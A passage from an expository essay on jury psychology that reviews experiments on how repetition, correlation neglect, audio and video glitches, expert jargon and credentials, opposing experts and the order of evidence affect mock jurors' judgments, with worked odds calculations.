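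Knowing the group's views gave people some protection against the effect of repetition. When the speaker belonged to a fictitious Belgian party, three statements instead of one raised estimates of support within the party from 43 to 63 percent. When the speaker was a Republican arguing for a more moderate line on abortion, students already knew roughly where the party stood, and repetition had no significant effect. But this protection may not last long. In another experiment, Princeton students read a fellow student's arguments for opening professional schools, which most of the campus opposed. Repetition made no difference when they estimated student opinion immediately. After five minutes reading an unrelated article, those who had read three statements from one student put support at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those who had read one.

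This doesn't show that Jim persuaded anybody. In a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, students who read three arguments for comprehensive exams from the same student were no more persuaded than those who read only one argument. Weaver and colleagues suggest that these students already knew their peers disliked such exams. Whether or not that explains the result, a juror may overestimate how many people share a view without adopting it.

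### When both sides repeat themselves

In most of these experiments, nobody contradicts the repeated claim. In a dispute, the store's lawyer may say five times that the manager wanted to save working time, while Thornton's lawyer says five times that the manager wanted to intimidate the union. If both claims become equally familiar, the gains should roughly cancel out, and only a side that repeats itself more should have an advantage. This is an inference from the fluency account, though, and direct tests with opposing advocates are hard to find.

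Under the referential theory, the two sides might gain even less. Ye and colleagues describe an argument by Udry and Barber that repetition raises belief only if the repeated statements agree in meaning, so statements that connect the same people and events in inconsistent ways would not reinforce each other. Two incompatible stories about the manager may therefore help either side less than one uncontested story would. A contradiction also prompts the judge to ask which side is right, and questions of that kind shrink the illusory truth effect when people ask them early.

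An advocate can also repeat a claim too often. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students a message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose at first and then fell, as the students began to think of more objections. O'Donnell and colleagues point out that most studies of repeated misinformation stop at two or three presentations, so nobody knows where the turning point lies for testimony, or whether there is one. Real witnesses and jurors may hear a claim many more times than this, but over weeks, and spacing generally improves memory. A lawyer who makes the same point five times in ten minutes is probably more likely to lose agreement than one who makes it once a day for a week.

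To rebut the claim that the car was speeding, the defence normally has to mention it, which makes the claim more familiar. O'Donnell and colleagues summarise conflicting evidence on whether this weakens the rebuttal. In studies by Skurnik and colleagues (2005), Nyhan and Reifler (2010), and Peter and Koch (2016), restating a falsehood to correct it could backfire, and people often remembered the falsehood as true. But Ecker and colleagues found in 2017 and 2020 that corrections that restated the falsehood worked better than those that left it out.

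Timing may explain the disagreement. In the studies that found a backfire effect, people usually saw the claim and the verdict on it together. In the studies by Ecker and colleagues, they read the claim first and the correction later, when they already had a belief to revise. In a trial, a rebuttal also usually comes after the claim, so the Ecker studies are probably the better guide.

Ye and colleagues' figures also suggest that a clear correction can outweigh familiarity. When people learned during the first exposure that a statement was false, they later rated it slightly less true than new statements (an effect of −0.18). The effect was much larger (−1.12) when people were told afterwards which statements had been false, while simple labels had no reliable effect, although both estimates rest on a handful of results.

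An advocate's denial is less credible than any of these signals, because participants had reason to trust the experimenter who told them a statement was false, while a juror knows that the defence would deny the claim even if it were true. The nearest comparison is a label saying that fact-checkers dispute a headline, and such labels have had little effect in experiments. So the defence can probably risk stating the opponent's claim once, provided it then gives the jury a reason to reject it. Saying only "my client was not speeding" gives no such reason and still reminds the jury of speeding.

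### Counting the same evidence twice

Repetition can also mislead a judge even when it doesn't change how a claim feels, because the judge may treat each hearing of a report as new evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect, a failure to allow for what different reports have in common.

Suppose a neighbour says that the driver was looking at a phone, and that this report is twice as likely if the driver was negligent as if not. Its likelihood ratio is 2. The jury hears the neighbour say it, then hears a police officer repeat what the neighbour said, then hears the prosecutor quote the officer. The two retellings add nothing, so if the odds were even at first they should now be

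1 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

which is a probability of 67 percent. A juror who counts every hearing as independent gets

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

or 89 percent. Now let the defence produce one item of its own, a phone record that is three times as likely if the driver was not negligent. The correct odds fall to 2/3, a probability of 40 percent, and the defence is ahead. The juror who triple-counts the neighbour arrives at 8/3, or 73 percent, and sides with the prosecution. In this case repetition has reversed the verdict, even though the juror understood each item perfectly well.

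A juror can also make the opposite error. If three neighbours had each seen the phone for themselves, 8 would be the right figure, but a juror who counted their accounts as one would arrive at only 2. The participants in Foster's experiment may have made both errors, since they gave one witness's repetitions the same weight as three witnesses' agreement.

Repeating an irrelevant point might persuade someone through familiarity, but not through double counting. The union contract in Thornton's case has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of motive, and 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. Someone who only double-counts could therefore hear about the contract any number of times without changing their mind about the motive, while someone who goes by familiarity might still come to find the store's account more convincing. The remedies also differ. Telling the jury that the officer got the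 story from the neighbour removes the reason for double counting, but it may not remove the effect of familiarity, since repetition influenced Weaver's students even though they knew that Jim had made all three comments.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested double counting with money at stake. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from the signals of four independent, equally reliable computers, A to D. In one condition, they saw all four signals. In the other, they saw A's signal and three reports that each averaged A's signal with one of the others. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work backwards to the original signals.

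If A's signal is 10 and the other three are each 2, the best estimate is their average, 4. The participant in the second condition sees 10, 6, 6 and 6, and simply averaging these gives 7. A's signal then has a weight of 62.5 percent when it should be 25. Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Most could do the necessary arithmetic. The hard part was seeing that the problem called for it, and their estimates improved a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying signals.

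In *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) analyse a mathematical model of a group whose members repeatedly update their opinions after listening to the people they are connected to, and treat what they hear each time as new. They call this failure to adjust for repetition "persuasion bias". A member's influence depends on how many others listen to that person, how much attention those listeners get, and how good the person's information is. A well-connected member can therefore pull everyone towards a poorly supported view without meaning to mislead. The same could happen in a jury room if several jurors repeat one juror's recollection of the testimony as if they had remembered it themselves.

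People don't always ignore shared origins. Pillai and Fazio mention two studies in which agreement carried less weight when the sources all depended on the same data, and one by Yousif and colleagues (2019) that found the opposite. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest one reason the findings are mixed, since people can correct for the overlap once somebody has made it obvious. An opposing advocate has a strong incentive to point out the overlap, while a neutral witness who merely passes on a story has none and may not know that the others got it from the same place.

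### Delivering the same words over a bad line

The cleanest tests of fluency in court change only the sound quality of the testimony. Bild and colleagues asked 195 people to imagine being jurors and played them recordings of two boys, one describing a trip to the cinema and the other a visit to the doctor. One recording was clear and the other had an echo. Among the 157 people who could describe both accounts afterwards, the clear witness scored 4.07 out of 5 for credibility, reliability and trustworthiness, and the witness with the echo scored 3.72.

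In a second experiment, Bild and colleagues found that people remembered testimony less accurately when the audio had an echo. They correctly recognised 66 percent of the facts in the testimony and wrongly accepted 38 percent of false ones, compared with 72 and 32 percent after clear audio. Bild and colleagues were checking whether poor sound might help people, as hard-to-read print had in a 2008 study by Song and Schwarz. People in that study spotted misleading questions more often when the print was hard to read, apparently because the difficulty made them think harder.

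In their third experiment, participants read a trial summary about a parent whose car had hit a child outside a school, and rated the driver's guilt. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far the car had been from the child when the child ran out. One witness's audio had an echo. When participants rated guilt again, their ratings moved towards the side whose witness had clear audio. Audio quality accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in these shifts that the rest of the design did not explain.

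Bild and colleagues kept only the 118 of 205 participants who could state both distances correctly, so the result does not come from jurors missing the key fact. Excluding so many people is a weakness, because the echo may have affected who passed the check, and those who remained may not be typical. A court cannot exclude jurors who misheard, so the total effect of poor audio in a real hearing could well be larger.

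Later work on job interviews found an effect in the same direction. Alabama Public Radio (2025) describes a Yale study in which hundreds of people each heard one recording, either clear or tinny, as if from a cheap microphone. Listeners found the tinny speakers less intelligent and less convincing. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, report the Yale hiring ratings as 76.0 out of 100 for the clear recording and 68.5 for the distorted one. In their own experiment, 299 people watched AI-generated applicants. Low audio quality lowered ratings by 6.4 points, but medium quality did no measurable harm. A witness with an ordinary connection is therefore probably at no disadvantage against one with studio-quality audio.

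Interruptions in the picture also affect how people judge a speaker. Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson (2025), in *Video call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes*, added small faults to recorded and live calls. Brucks told WQCS (2025) that the team put short freezes in the pauses between words, so viewers missed nothing the speaker said. In one experiment, 497 people listened to medical advice. Nature Asia (2025) reports that 77 percent felt confident about working with the adviser when the call had no glitches, compared with 61 percent when it did.

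The researchers also examined 472 real parole hearings held online. Applicants got parole in 60 percent of the hearings without glitches and 48 percent of those with them. The glitches were not randomly assigned, and applicants with poor connections may have had other disadvantages, so the 12-point gap is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Brucks and colleagues doubt that fluency is the main explanation here. They argue that a frozen or distorted face breaks the illusion of sitting across from someone and makes the speaker seem eerie. If they are right, a court with a poor connection might do better to turn off the video, as long as the sound is clear.

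## Technical language and experts who contradict each other

Jurors can hear every word of a witness's testimony and still not understand it, most often when the witness is an expert. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a 1991 survey of 529 civil trials by Gross and Syverud. Experts testified in 86 percent of the trials, with an average of nearly four per trial. In 57 percent, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field.

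A juror who can't understand either expert will still notice where each works, how technical each sounds, how long each talks and how many points each makes.

### Credentials

Cooper and colleagues tested whether credentials count for more when testimony is hard to follow. They showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a fictitious trial, in which a man claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The defendant company admitted that he had been exposed, so the only dispute was whether PCBs had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified that they had, and an epidemiologist testified for the company.

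The researchers varied the biochemist's background and language. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, a post at a similar one and 45 published articles on cancer. In others he had studied at little-known institutions, taught at a large state university and published much less. He described liver disease in animals either in plain language or as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The company's expert was eminent and hard to follow in every version.

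| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Votes for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Moderate | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Moderate | 83% | 70% |

When the biochemist used technical language, strong credentials nearly doubled the average estimate. When he spoke plainly, his credentials made no significant difference, and if anything the less distinguished version did slightly better. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expect an eminent professor to sound complicated and react badly when he doesn't, but they did not test this.

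Suppose a juror would say 49 percent after hearing the less distinguished biochemist and 96 percent after hearing the same words from the more distinguished one. By the odds formula, that juror is treating the difference in credentials as a likelihood ratio of about 25. This is hard to justify, because both versions of the witness had a doctorate and had published original research, and the opposing expert was as eminent as the better-qualified version.

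The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. Cooper and colleagues report the difference between 91 and 64 percent as highly significant (p = 0.001), but the two groups had only 12 and 16 jurors, so the percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16. The same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly one time in five. The probability estimates are better evidence, although they come from the same small groups.

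It is also unclear whether jurors relied on credentials because they had lost track of the testimony. They answered about 7.3 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, and the technical version did not lower their scores. They may have remembered what the biochemist said without being able to judge whether it was sound, which a memory test wouldn't measure.

The experiment can't measure accuracy, because nobody can say whether PCBs caused a fictitious man's cancer. But the same evidence produced very different conclusions, and it is hard to see how both could be reasonable. Cross-examination or deliberation might have turned the jurors' attention back to the content of the testimony, but the experiment included neither.

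Jurors can also hold an expert's career against the expert. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three experiments on pay, credentials and how often an expert testifies. Participants had a low opinion of experts who testified often and were highly paid for it. According to the NSF, the American science agency that funded Cooper's research, pay and credentials both had larger effects when the testimony was complex.

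A careful judge has some reason to distrust a highly paid expert, since the money may influence the testimony. But the fee is a crude guide to bias, because an expert may charge a lot simply because their opinions are good and in demand. A lawyer who can't answer the testimony can also still ask about the fee. If both experts charge the same, the fee can't help a juror choose between them. These experiments measured how people perceived the experts, so they don't show whether distrust of high fees leads to better verdicts.

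### When difficulty passes for expertise

If people believe what they find easy to process, technical language should put them off, and sometimes it does. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, an experiment with 650 people, jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined the terms. It also reduced readers' interest in science and their sense that they understood it.

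*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand, but under some conditions it also made them more satisfying, because people assumed that the unfamiliar words filled gaps in the explanation.

If a toxicologist says that a drug stopped a man's heart because it is bad for the heart, any juror can see that this explains very little. If the toxicologist says instead that the drug stopped his heart through its cardiotoxicity, the juror may assume that a specialist would recognize a mechanism in that word, but "cardiotoxic" just means poisonous to the heart. The juror's assumption is sensible with an honest expert, who mostly uses technical terms because they convey a lot in a few words, but it also gives an advocate an easy way to hide a gap in an argument.

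The setting also matters. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* reports a randomised experiment in which laypeople judged what an expert had written in online health forums.

An expert who used little jargon seemed less competent to readers, but also more honest and better disposed towards them. Heavy jargon made the information more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in a forum where patients go for advice.

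In the PCB trial, jargon neither helped nor hurt the plaintiff's expert overall, though one might expect it to hurt because jurors are closer to the patients. The plaintiff got 21 of 28 votes when his expert used technical language and 19 of 26 when the expert used plain language. But the eminent biochemist did better with technical language, while the less eminent one did slightly better without it. The most likely explanation is that difficult language helps a speaker when listeners already believe the speaker knows the subject and expect such language in that setting, and otherwise just makes the message hard to follow.

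Plain language also carries a risk. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* cites work by Scharrer and colleagues on the "easiness effect", in which people who read a simplified text overestimate how well they understand the subject. A juror who has heard a simplified explanation of toxicology may feel able to reject the opposing toxicologist's testimony.

All these experiments measured satisfaction, credibility or felt understanding, not whether jargon makes people worse at telling sound explanations from unsound ones.

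### Length and the number of arguments

People who can't assess arguments can still judge a case by how many it contains. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong cases they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. They cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. When the issue affected the listeners personally, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were good.

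A judge who counts items can easily pick the wrong side, as would happen in Thornton's case if the store's one memo outweighed his two items together.

The word "good" needs care here, though. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a conference paper on what Petty and Cacioppo meant by strong and weak arguments, points out that they defined strength by its effects. A strong message produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it carefully. By that definition, a fallacy is a strong argument if people respond favourably to it even after careful thought. O'Keefe noted in 1990 that the definition also protects the theory, because if careful listeners reacted the same way to both kinds of argument, researchers would conclude that the arguments had not differed in strength.

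The same problem affects the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, in which students responded to strong arguments when the exam was coming soon. The experiment shows that involved listeners react to content, but not whether they recognise better reasoning. Testing that requires arguments whose quality researchers can establish without asking the audience.

### Can jurors spot a flawed study?

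Some scientific study designs are objectively worse than others. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. In one version, the study was sound. In another, it had no control group, so there was nothing to compare the results with. A third version had a confound, meaning the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result. In a fourth, the experimenter's expectations could influence the outcome.

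People rated the sound study above the version without a control group, but not above the other two flawed versions. A missing control group is perhaps the easiest flaw to notice, since a reader only has to ask what the results were compared with.

The legal system expects opposing experts to help jurors do this. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* explains that the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision treated opposing experts as an effective safeguard against bad science. Levett and Margaret Kovera tested that assumption in a 2008 experiment, which Kovera's *Expert Evidence* lists among her publications.

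In one experiment, researchers gave people a trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Some readers saw no opposing expert, some saw a prosecution expert who gave standard opposing testimony, and others saw one who addressed the methods of the defence expert's study. An opposing expert made readers sceptical of all the expert testimony. If opposing experts were an effective safeguard, criticism of the methods should have damaged the flawed research and left the sound research mostly intact. Readers also gave more guilty verdicts when there was an opposing expert, regardless of how good the defence's research was or whether the opponent had discussed its methods.

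The distinction between sensitivity and scepticism is easiest to see with made-up ratings. Suppose jurors rate a study's quality from 0 to 10:

| Jurors' situation | Sound study | Flawed study | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Opposing expert makes them more sensitive | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Opposing expert makes them more sceptical | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

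If an opposing expert makes jurors more sensitive to quality, the gap between their ratings of sound and flawed studies widens. If the expert makes them more sceptical, their average rating falls. Suppose jurors rely on any study they rate above 5, and eight of every ten studies in court are sound. Without an opposing expert, they accept all ten and are right about the eight sound ones. Sensitive jurors accept only the sound studies and are right about all ten, while sceptical jurors reject everything and are right only about the two flawed ones.

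Sensitive and sceptical jurors both give the flawed study a 3, so an experiment that includes only bad science can't tell them apart. In one simulated sexual assault trial, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about matching hairs. They gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the testimony's limits, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The jurors were right to discount this testimony, but the same expert might also have persuaded them to discount a valid DNA match.

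Levett and Kovera's experiment included the sound version of the study needed for the comparison. Readers showed one hint of sensitivity to the study's quality. They rated the sound version above one without a control group only if the opposing expert had discussed the study's methods, and the difference was only marginally significant. In a later overview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time.

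### Opposing experts when the right answer is known

Ratings of a study's quality don't directly measure whether people reach correct verdicts. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, measured accuracy directly by replacing the trial with maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank.

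Before each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then recommended an answer to the other students. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. The students knew there was one expert of each kind, but not which was which. An experimenter read out the recommendations so that the students couldn't judge the experts by their voices.

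Boudreau and McCubbins called students sophisticated if their SAT maths score was above the sample's median. The rest were not weak by national standards, as some had scored as high as the 87th percentile. A student who answers every problem, and is right with probability p, earns on average

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 cents

so 7 cents corresponds to being right 57 percent of the time, and 35 cents to 85 percent.

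| Condition | Less sophisticated (cents per problem) | More sophisticated (cents per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 |
| Opposing experts, recommendations only | 7 | 19 |
| Opposing experts who exchange reasons | 27 | 34 |
| Opposing experts, $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 |
| Opposing experts, $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 |

Bare recommendations did not help the less sophisticated students, because a student who can't solve the problem learns nothing when one expert says "a" and the other says "b". In *Nothing But the Truth?*, an earlier analysis of these experiments with 324 participants, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that recommendations did help when both experts told the truth. Students seem to have assumed that if the two adversaries agreed, they were probably right. That is a good rule, but it is less useful in court, where opposing experts have usually been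 hired because they disagree.

The students did much better when the experts could give reasons. Each expert could make up to three arguments and reply to the other, and the students read a transcript. The helpful expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so their recommendations always conflicted and any improvement had to come from the reasons. This is some of the clearest evidence that unsophisticated judges can respond to merit when two advocates contradict each other.

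With reasons, the difference between the two groups was still 7 cents, the same as among students with no experts. Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But it was significant among students with no experts only because that estimate was more precise. Both groups improved a great deal, and there is little sign that the weaker one caught up.

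Hearing the experts exchange reasons helped students on easy problems but not on hard ones, which fewer than half of the unaided students got right. On easy problems, reasons raised average earnings from 25 to 45 cents. On hard problems, students earned 13 cents with recommendations alone and 12 cents with reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult for most students to follow, or that the experts had resorted to accusing each other of lying.

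Penalties for lying also worked on hard problems, where students earned 36 cents with the $1 penalty and 40 cents with the $15 penalty. The hostile expert had no reason to lie under the larger penalty. There were typically 11 other students, so a completely successful lie earned the expert $5.50 but cost $15, a net loss of $9.50. Telling the truth could lose the expert at most $5.50. Lying could still be profitable with the $1 penalty, but that penalty also made the experts significantly more truthful.

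Because the experimenters knew the right answer and punished every lie, students in these conditions could rely on a recommendation without understanding the problem. It is doubtful how far this carries over to court, where the nearest equivalent is perjury law. A toxicologist who picks the most convenient of three defensible estimates hasn't lied, and there may be nobody in the courtroom who can show that the estimate is wrong.

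### One expert on each side

The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's study at least knew how the experts were divided. A jury that hears one toxicologist on each side does not know what other toxicologists think. Journalists create a similar problem when they interview one expert on each side of a question that most experts consider settled. Critics call the result false balance, because an equal number of speakers makes the question look open.

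One remedy, which the BBC has adopted, is to interview both sides and also say where most experts stand. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting. Koehler (2016) tested it in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* by showing all participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side distinguished less clearly than the others did between lopsided and divided panels when rating how far the experts agreed. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about a third less likely to believe that there was a consensus.

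Everyone had the exact count, so this is a real loss of accuracy about what experts think. Koehler did not test whether people also ended up with worse beliefs about the issues themselves. He had climate change in mind when he began, but the issues he used were economic questions and the merits of films, as the University of Waterloo's *We're easily confused about what experts really think* reports.

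Imundo and Rapp studied climate change. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that presenting both sides as equals led people to doubt the scientific consensus. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, also from Northwestern, reports that the source of the contrarian view made no difference, but that people gave the view less weight if they also read a statement stressing how widely experts agreed.

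This result and Koehler's can be compatible if information about the consensus repairs part of the damage done by conflicting comments. Koehler compared people who had only the exact count with people who also had the two comments, and found that the comments still misled them. Among people who read both views, Imundo and Rapp found that adding the statement helped.

In one respect, a trial gives a more distorted picture of expert opinion than a news report does, because each party looks for an expert who agrees with it. If only 3 toxicologists in 100 hold a view, a party that needs one of them can probably find one. The jury will then see one expert on each side whether the field is split 97 to 3 or 50 to 50. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is therefore close to 1, and it should hardly change a juror's estimate of how experts are divided.

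## Order of presentation and the shape of the story

When each side calls one toxicologist, one of them has to testify first. Primacy means that what a judge hears first has extra influence, and recency means that what the judge hears last does. Neither should occur under the odds formula, because multiplying by 4 and then by 1/3 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order.

Legal systems differ on who speaks last. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) compares American federal criminal trials, where the prosecution makes the first closing argument and also replies to the defence, with German trials, where the defendant speaks last. Because American prosecutors speak both first and last, they benefit from either a primacy effect or a recency effect.

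### What a delay does

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund had students read an argument for one side of a controversial question and then one for the other. Their final opinions were closer to the side they had read first, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". However, later results were mixed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many of the experiments that Carl Hovland and colleagues began to publish in the 1950s found primacy, but others found recency, where the side presented last has more influence, or no effect of order.

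Miller and Campbell suspected that timing was responsible. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes their 1959 experiment, in which they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material formed one block and all the defendant's formed another. People got the second block either straight after the first or a week later, and they gave their opinion either as soon as they had finished the second block or after another week.

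The side presented first did better when the two blocks came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later. The side presented last did better when a week separated the blocks and people gave their opinion immediately after the second. Neither side had a clear advantage under the other two schedules.

Two facts about memory can explain this pattern. People forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly, and learning one message can interfere with learning the next. Suppose each side's influence depends on how well people remember it. Let the first message have a strength of 10 when fresh, 5 after a week and 4 after two weeks. The second also starts at 10, but because of the interference it falls to 4 after a week. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce all four results:

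| Gap between the sides | Opinion given | Strength of first side | Strength of second side | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| None | A week later | 5 | 4 | First |
| One week | At once | 5 | 10 | Second |
| One week | A week later | 4 | 4 | Neither |

A delay between the two sides' messages turns primacy into recency, because the first message has faded from memory while the second is still fresh. A long trial has similar timing, since the defence usually begins its case days after the prosecution began, and the jury retires soon after the evidence ends. Closing arguments may weaken the effect by reminding jurors of what both sides said.

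### How judging one item at a time can produce recency

Recency also appears in experiments that last ten minutes, where people have had little time to forget anything. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) explains it by the way people revise a belief. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the updating formula as

new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

where s is the strength of the new item and R is a reference point. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, R is 0, belief runs from 0 to 1, and s runs from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly for it). The weight w depends on how far the belief has room to move. It equals the old belief when the item counts against the claim, and one minus the old belief when the item counts in favour.

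Suppose a juror starts at 0.5 on whether a defendant is guilty. A witness places the defendant at the scene (s = +0.6), and another gives the defendant an equally strong alibi (s = −0.6). If the prosecution's witness comes first, the juror's belief moves as follows:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32

If the alibi comes first:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68

In the belief-adjustment model, the same two witnesses leave the juror at 32 percent if the supporting witness testifies first and at 68 percent if the opposing witness does. In the first order, the juror's belief rises from 50 to 80 percent and then falls below 50, because opposing evidence lowers a high belief more than a low one. The odds formula would also raise the belief from 50 to 80 percent after an item with a likelihood ratio of 4, but an opposing item with a ratio of 1/4 would return it to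 exactly 50.

With one item of strength s in favour and one of strength t against, the final beliefs under the two orders should differ by s × t, whatever the starting belief. Here the difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Strong evidence on both sides should therefore produce more recency than weak evidence, and two items that point the same way should produce none. A test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found recency with conflicting evidence, and more recency when the items were further apart in strength. People still showed the effect after training meant to help them understand the task.

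All this assumes that the juror revises their belief after each item, which Hogarth and Einhorn called step-by-step judgment. In end-of-sequence judgment, people give one answer at the end. For short, simple tasks judged this way, the model predicts primacy, because people start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything else, which tends to be too small. For complex tasks, it predicts recency in both kinds of judgment. Holding a lot of evidence in mind is hard, so people are expected to revise as they go even if nobody asks them to.

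Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt, using a case loosely based on Sally Clark's. In the first study, 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either the prosecution or the defence first. Some gave a probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each block of four. Among those who judged piece by piece, the final probability averaged 67 percent when the prosecution came last and 48 percent when the defence did, and verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among those who judged in blocks, the order made no significant difference to either measure.

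In the second study, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a block. The averages were 61 percent with the prosecution last and 55 percent with the defence last, not a significant difference. So recency seems to have depended on taking the last side's evidence one piece at a time. This supports the step-by-step half of the model but contradicts its prediction for complex cases, unless eight pieces of evidence were too few to make the case complex.

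Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, which gives each person's likelihood ratio. People who judged the evidence piece by piece mostly ended each step close to the probability their ratios implied. This is surprising, since fixed ratios give the same final answer in any order. Perhaps the order changed how strong people thought each item was, or small errors at each step added up. People who judged in blocks followed their ratios less closely. When the defence came last, their ratios implied a 63 percent probability of guilt, but they settled on 50 percent.

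Judging piece by piece therefore made people more consistent with their own view of each item but more sensitive to the order of the items. If a court asked jurors to record a probability after every witness, they might assess each witness carefully and still reach a verdict that favours whoever spoke last.

### Conflicting results from mock trials

According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the legal scholar Lawson reviewed the research in 1968 and thought it reasonably safe to predict that primacy influences jurors. Most later experiments suggest the opposite, with a few important exceptions.

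Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier studies had not simulated courtroom procedure properly. He kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Mock jurors returned the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first. Costabile and Klein (2005) reported the opposite in *Finishing Strong*, where a critical piece of incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late in the trial than when it came early. This held whether or not the evidence was admissible, and how well jurors remembered the evidence may partly explain the effect.

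Engel and colleagues ran two experiments in Bonn with a case about money missing from a company safe. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave law students a murder case with four pieces of evidence, two against the suspect and two in favour.

| Study | What changed place | Position with more influence | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington | The prosecution's strongest witnesses and testimony | First | More guilty verdicts when they came first |
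| Costabile and Klein | One critical piece of incriminating evidence | Last | More guilty verdicts when it came last |
| Engel and colleagues, study 1 (221 people) | Incriminating evidence all first, or mixed with the rest | Last | 32% convictions with exculpating evidence last, 40% with mixed evidence (not significant) |
| Engel and colleagues, study 2 (332 people) | As above, plus a version with exculpating evidence first | Last | About 25 percentage points between the two one-sided orders |
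| Maegherman and colleagues (407 people) | Two incriminating and two exonerating items | Last, for ratings of guilt (52.5 against 42.3 out of 100) | No significant difference |

The 32 and 40 percent figures come from the version of the Bonn study published in 2020, as Temple Law School reports. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.21). But the estimated probability of guilt, a more sensitive measure, differed significantly. The second study is stronger evidence because it compared the two extremes, and the difference in convictions between them was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

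Unlike most mock trials, the Bonn case has a calculated answer. By the odds formula, the twelve items of evidence made the defendant more than 99.9 percent likely to be guilty. Participants' average estimates were far lower in every order, and lowest when the exculpating evidence came last. Engel and colleagues conclude that the defendant should have the last word, as a protection against false convictions. That may well be good policy, but in this case putting the exculpating evidence last moved estimates further from the calculated answer.

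### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers changing different aspects of the order. Pennington varied where the strongest evidence of guilt came, while the Bonn experiments varied which side's evidence came last. Both results could hold in the same trial. A prosecutor might gain by opening with the best witness, because that witness affects how jurors understand the others, and still be at a disadvantage because the defence speaks afterwards.

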